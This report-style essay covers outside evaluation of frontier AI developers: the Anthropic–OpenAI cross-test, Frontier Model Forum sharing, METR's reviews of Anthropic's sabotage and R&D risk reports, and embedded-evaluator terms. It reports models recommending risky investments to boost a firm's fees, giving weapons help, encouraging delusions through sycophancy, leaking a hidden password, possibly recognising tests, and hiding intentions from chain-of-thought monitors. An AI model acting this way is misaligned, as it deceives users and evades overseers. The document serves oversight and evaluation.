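Anthropic's largest test used one AI model to examine another. A version of Claude played the user, inventing scenarios from 250 starting prompts across about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually with no indication of which model it was judging. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4.1 advised a wealth management firm about a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income. The model proposed putting 55% of her money into shares and other risky assets, including cryptocurrency, because this would raise the firm's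 fees. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and planned attacks, often after a simple, direct request.

All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In the worst cases, a model questioned a user's delusions at first but began to encourage them after a few more messages. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Anthropic therefore reported a serious fault in its own leading model, which makes its criticism of OpenAI's models more credible.

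OpenAI hid passwords in Claude's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing them. In one case, Opus 4's reasoning identified the trick and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but its answer revealed it anyway. OpenAI (2025) also found that reasoning before answering did not always help, since Opus 4 did worse with it than without it in tests for scheming. In the factual tests, the Claude models often declined to answer, which kept them from inventing answers, but they were still often wrong when they did answer.

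Neither company treated the results as a ranking. OpenAI's team had written some of its prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so those prompts could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and its software did not work with o3-pro. The artificial scenarios may also have provoked behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use.

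The larger limitation is that both companies tested only models already on the market. GPT-5 came out in August, before the reports but too late to be tested. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, training runs or internal use of models. Developers would be especially reluctant to show those to a rival, so this kind of testing will probably stay limited to public products. Within that limit, it worked well. OpenAI said the results supported its existing research priorities, and Anthropic used the exercise to improve its own tests.

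Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take a lot of organising. They preferred to publish the testing tools so that anyone could use them. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard testing software, and thought that institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI could help supply it.

### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

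Companies can also warn one another about a danger without testing each other's products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. Of these six, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Its signatories included xAI and Nvidia, which were not Forum members.

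In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and new capabilities that cause concern. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and poisoned training data as examples of weaknesses, and its *Progress Update* lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats among the subjects. If one company discovers a prompt that gets around its safeguards against biological weapons, the others can check whether the same prompt works on their models before an attacker tries it.

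Sharing is voluntary, which matters most for news about a company's own new capabilities, because that news could help its rivals. Members have a much clearer interest in sharing evidence against a common opponent. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a copycat model on the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carries the report, including US officials' estimate that unauthorised copying costs American companies billions of dollars in profit each year. Copies may lack the original's safeguards, so detecting them has some value for safety, but it also protects the members' income.

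Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more ambitious body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write practical benchmarks for the companies' public commitments on safety and help developers test models before release. It might also assess models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, about becoming its chief executive.

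*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned authority modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and it works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without a government regulator behind the authority, a company that disliked its verdict could leave.

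Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. A few days after news of the plan broke, he drafted an accord that is closer to his view than to the other three companies'. Under it, each signatory has its own controls, auditor and committee, and the accord leaves joint standards to future meetings.

### How antitrust law limits cooperation

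American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices or limiting output. Courts are usually more lenient towards joint work on standards or security, and weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. A company that tells its rivals about a jailbreak runs little legal risk, because each can fix its own product and keep competing. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to limit output.

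Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to explain why their case was different.

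This risk became concrete in September 2026. Musk, Altman and the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay of 12 September on slowing AI development. Six days after it appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal, but the plaintiffs may get further with the private talks about a joint safety framework, which OpenAI had confirmed that month.

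Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about the question, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing vulnerabilities or running joint tests, which the companies have already done without an exemption. It would not protect a joint slowdown from private suits like the subscribers', so companies that want to slow down together need Congress to act. A broad exemption would also be risky, because companies could discuss a competitor's prices in the same meeting as a biological threat.

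### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

The accord is at least the third set of voluntary promises from this industry, and researchers have scored the previous two. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored what 16 companies had made public, using a detailed guide based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them scoring zero.

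A company that scored zero here published nothing that earned credit, but it may still have protected its weights. Companies have some reason to keep their security measures secret. The study is therefore better evidence of how open companies are than of how they behave, although the public gains little from a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 required companies to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from across the twelve would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or specify which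 capabilities would make it pause development.

Companies can fairly object that AI developers lack the decades of accident data that nuclear engineers use to calculate risks. The missing thresholds for pausing are harder to excuse, because the companies had promised in Seoul to set limits. The study graded only what the frameworks contain, not whether companies follow them.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, including training data, computing power and how people use a model. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The indicators and the companies covered also changed, which may explain part of the fall. A high score doesn't mean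 that a model is safe, because a developer could be fully open about a dangerous one. IBM, which came first, doesn't build the most capable models.

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge safety more directly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

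The institute has campaigned for a pause in frontier development, so critics can reasonably suspect bias in its choice of questions. The panel's letter grades also rely more on judgement than Stanford's yes-or-no indicators do. But the institute's politics alone don't easily explain the ranking, because the top-ranked companies were building some of the most powerful models in the world.

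## How do outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

These scores are based on what companies chose to disclose. An evaluator who can see internal evidence can check whether what a company publishes is accurate. METR had this kind of access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, assessed how four companies use AI internally, and placed its own staff in a company's offices.

### Reviewing a company's risk report

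In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and it asked METR to check the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and a version without the confidential passages. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. Team members could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

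METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of things that METR would otherwise have had to assume. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that the company had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and had never seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it got permission to test them by interviewing employees who hadn't read them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately.

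METR had interviewed only one employee when it published its review, and that employee's account broadly matched the company's answers. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good because a company that gives false answers risks its staff contradicting them in private.

One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. The company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to stop writing them down without removing the intentions, which would falsely reassure anyone who reads its reasoning.

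METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim by something like instinct, or recognise a test without writing that it had done so, and that Anthropic's tests could miss both. It still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the model's abilities were so limited. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor problems, after Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points.

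METR had no direct way to verify the estimates Anthropic shared of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions. METR found them fairly small and, on balance, justified, though it persuaded Anthropic to add some information about the computing estimates to the public version. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

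METR was also among the outsiders whose comments led OpenAI to change its experiments on the misuse of gpt-oss. METR published a summary of this "methodology review" in October 2025. Advice on an experiment's design can be more useful than comments on a finished report because it can improve the evidence.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It was again concerned that the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and was more confident in this because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

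The harshest review came in May, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the model was not close to automating research, including AI research, and so posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe that way. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model did too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative.

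The most important question in the survey of Anthropic employees was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. The survey also said Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged employees towards reassuring answers.

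Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR pointed this out and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

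METR wrote two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the expected corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. It had done the same in March. This is sensible because a company could otherwise erase a criticism from the record by fixing the report before anyone else saw it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, such as its own tests and the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without automating any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR therefore relied on a model's record in public use in both of its spring reviews. Reviewers won't have such a record for a model that is about to launch or one that never leaves the company, and their judgement would be most useful in those cases.

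Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review but didn't, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had been published.

### Assessing four companies at once

When outside evaluators review a company's risk report, the company has already chosen which risks to discuss and what evidence to present. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question itself, asking how likely the AI agents that companies use internally are to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

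METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR says that each company gave it access to its best internal models, including their raw chain of thought. METR also used questionnaires and private reports, and the companies approved what it disclosed about them. In a private report, METR can warn a company about a weakness that would help attackers if it became public.

METR said that, apart from cases noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. But this kind of exercise depends on companies volunteering, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the four that took part. The assessment's dates were also fixed, so it would not have covered a stronger model that a company started using on 17 March.

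### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR studied a single company, Anthropic, in much more depth. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI, which helps determine how quickly the risks grow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and test scores.

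METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a figure of 1.9 from a measure similar to the one behind the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher partly because it could include models that the company had not released. In informal Slack polls, employees had also estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up one worker does not speed up a whole company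 by the same amount.

The public could check very little of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

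Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. This is a better reason than trade secrecy alone, but it will apply to almost any strong evidence about how a company speeds up its research. Readers should therefore expect heavy redactions whenever evaluators study this subject, and will have to judge METR's conclusion largely by METR's reputation.

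While at Anthropic, METR also reviewed part of the company's August risk report and found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording sounded much more certain than Anthropic was, although it was not false, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Without METR's review, nobody outside Anthropic could have known about this uncertainty.

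In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a comment included in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' findings from the assessment, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy. An outside evaluator could therefore dispute Anthropic's reading of its threshold, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been crossed.

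### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

McCandlish described the eleven-week assessment as separate from embedded evaluation, the longer-term arrangement that both Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. That month, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

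In private talks, however, both companies still wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for a story carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

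These fears are reasonable, because an evaluator who has read a developer's training code could save a competitor months of work without copying any files. A ban on working for two companies at once addresses this risk directly, and does the public little harm if enough other people can do the job. Letting a company control the text of a report is a much cruder remedy, because the information it most wants to protect is often what a reader needs to judge the AI's risks. Having employees watch the evaluators might also protect secrets, but few people would criticise their employer to an evaluator in front of a colleague.

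Both companies disputed Reuters' account to some degree. Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it sought approval only over the redaction of confidential information, not over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Such a limit can still cover a lot. For example, a contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

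In its September principles for outside assessors, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before findings were published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is normal when someone finds a security hole, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that a company has ignored its own rules.

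More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any limits on their access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in them by then.

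### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It is creating three tiers of access, which CNA describes:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
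- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute these in public.
- Those in the highest tier have similar rights to publish, along with access like an employee's.

Only METR was in the highest tier at first. SecureBio started in the lowest, reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

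A company has good reason to give outsiders access to confidential information gradually. But an evaluator in the lowest tier needs Anthropic's permission both to publish a critical report and to move up a tier, which could make the evaluator cautious at first. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

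| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems seen | About what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with raw chain of thought, selected tests and past transcripts |
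| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Staff on an approved list; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
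| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI can block staff statements that Apollo cannot confirm independently | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Publication | METR's own risk assessments | Two reports | One report on released models; the full version goes to a board committee |

All three evaluators can tell the public when redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can place less trust in the conclusion, but it doesn't help them work out what the evidence was, as METR's November report showed.

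The differences over conversations may matter most in practice. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful evaluator would look for the records anyway. But it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have said, and an engineer who wanted to stay anonymous might not speak.

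Anthropic employees may share information with METR as freely as with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators permanently station in the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about access, but it makes METR's position sound more secure than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its evaluators to leave.

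Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. It can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

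The committee will therefore learn about models that are still unknown to the public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its unreleased products secret. But if Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived its users, it could tell the directors but might have to wait until OpenAI released the model to publish anything about it.

Under an agreement with OpenAI, METR will examine bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR will set its own priorities within the run and see copies of the model saved at different stages, along with records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors caught. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR has also run pilots to test how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their AI agents, and has a preliminary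 agreement with OpenAI for another pilot.

METR has access like an employee's at Anthropic, but access to only one training run at OpenAI. Since the same organisation is involved in both cases, doubts about its competence can't explain the difference. The OpenAI assessment could still produce more detailed evidence, though only about that run, because METR will be able to follow how the model's behaviour changed during training.

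Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), has a different role from the other evaluators. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an independent check.

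### Is this what OpenAI promised?

Many safety researchers thought that OpenAI's terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow tasks and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Employees learn from such messages which problems worry their colleagues and which warnings people ignored. Von Arx also wanted evaluators to interview more employees, who can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

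The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed made similar criticisms. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled seeing outside evaluators negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals. Balesni also recalled asking colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and getting no good answer. All three researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, so they have a reason to judge it harshly, but readers can compare the promise with the published terms.

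Transluce, which has no such dispute, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones also pointed to Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover much of what happens at an AI company.

Thezvi raised a different objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This may be the most serious gap. Apollo and METR could find that a model misbehaved in training, and Transluce could find that a test was weak, but nobody has the general task of checking whether staff followed OpenAI's rules when they decided to use a model. By contrast, METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices.

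OpenAI replied that standards are lacking and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for judging its safety claims. OpenAI told ITPro readers much the same in its announcement, where it said assessors may see things such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their needs.

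This is a fair defence of the pilots, but it doesn't show that they meet Altman's promise of "employee-like" access. Access to training records and unreleased models is a large improvement on what most outside evaluators had a year earlier. The agreements may also satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI cited in its announcement, but the accord is much vaguer than Altman's promise. "Employee-like" has a fairly plain meaning, and Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed a month earlier, shows that a company can come much closer to it.

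The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for assessors, which could ease the fear of losing secrets to a rival. If they do, OpenAI will have less reason to keep restricting whom its assessors can talk to. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should cover more models and look at how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether to release a model.

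## What do universities contribute, and what limits them?

Academics who advise the EU can get some internal information about AI companies through a regulator, while METR and Apollo Research can get it only if a company invites them. Other academics review the evidence for governments, test public models, or run joint studies with companies. University researchers have a strong reason to publish their findings because their careers depend on it, but they often need a company's data, money or computing power to do the work.

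### Sixty experts and the AI Office

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to help the AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission says most of them work in academia and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society. They serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice.

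The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers against the developer or close the alert, and the panel cannot force it to act.

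Panel members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the request to come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, with the support of a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office can refuse, and must consider the developer's trade secrets when it decides. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the colleagues assigned to the task may read the documents.

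In *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission to drop the references to trade secrets from its draft because panel members already have a legal duty of secrecy. The Commission kept the references. Shrishak's argument is persuasive, because the Office can refuse any request that is too broad and few people would see the documents anyway.

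The pay rules are a less obvious weakness. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Those alerts are the work most likely to raise a problem the Office has missed.

The panel also started late. In July 2025, the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before full enforcement began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it appointed the members only two months before that year ended.

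The panel later held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps officials, who often don't know what to ask a developer. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes these questions and the panel's plans, but mentions no qualified alert.

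Panel members must publish their interests, and they cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule will sometimes be hard to apply. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which now has an agreement to assess OpenAI's models. The regulation refers to the expert's own contracts, so the Commission has to judge how much an organisation's agreement matters.

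The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is also on the panel. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he is a professor there who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, and he will support the Office's assessments of general-purpose models. The University of Oxford (2025) has also described its strategic partnerships with leading AI companies. An adviser with no personal ties to such companies may therefore still have an employer that does, although a university's partnership doesn't give each of its professors a conflict of interest.

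### Reviewing the evidence for governments

Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a review of what scientists know about advanced AI. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full control over the content.

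The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on it. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore still accept it as a common account of the evidence, but they can also accept it without acting on it.

The International AI Safety Report's main difficulty is keeping up with the field. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that the report's lead writers published a "Key Update" between the first two editions because the field was moving "far too fast" for a single annual report. The second edition appeared more than five months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not cover the disclosure. More frequent updates would help, but the experts can review only the evidence available to them, and much of the evidence about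 internal models stays inside the companies.

### Testing a model without permission

Academics can produce new evidence without a company's help by testing models that anyone can use. For example, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, examines how models handle conflicts between a user's interests and the company's advertising income. A company that sells advertising has little reason to publish such a study of its own chatbot.

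This work has legal risks. Suppose a researcher tests a chatbot's safeguards by trying to get it to explain how to make a poison. The researcher types much the same prompts as a poisoner would, and probably breaks the company's terms of service. The company can then close the account or take legal action.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a review which found that none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a speaker said that people without connections to the major developers were especially afraid of losing their accounts, which had already happened to some researchers. Some also worried about their chances of getting a job at these companies. Developers give selected researchers permission to evaluate and red-team their models, but they might not choose their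 harshest critics.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to penalise researchers who test its models in good faith. Researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. The promise would hold even if their findings exposed the company to criticism. But if the company judges whether a researcher acted in good faith, it could withdraw the protection when it dislikes the result.

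HackerOne, a security company, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared framework that gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. It helps researchers only if the company behind the model has adopted it, and it is unclear which frontier developers, if any, have done so.

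The laws described earlier don't give outside academics the right to test a model's safeguards. California's SB 53 protects a developer's staff, and the AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people who work with a developer. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to support independent testing of this kind. A law would be more reliable than a voluntary promise, because a company could not cancel it after an embarrassing study.

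### What Facebook let academics study

A safe harbour would not let academics change a company's product or read its records, so they need the company's cooperation to do either. Before agreeing to a joint study, they need to know who chooses the question, who holds the data and who can stop publication. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election is a useful example because an outside observer recorded how the partnership worked.

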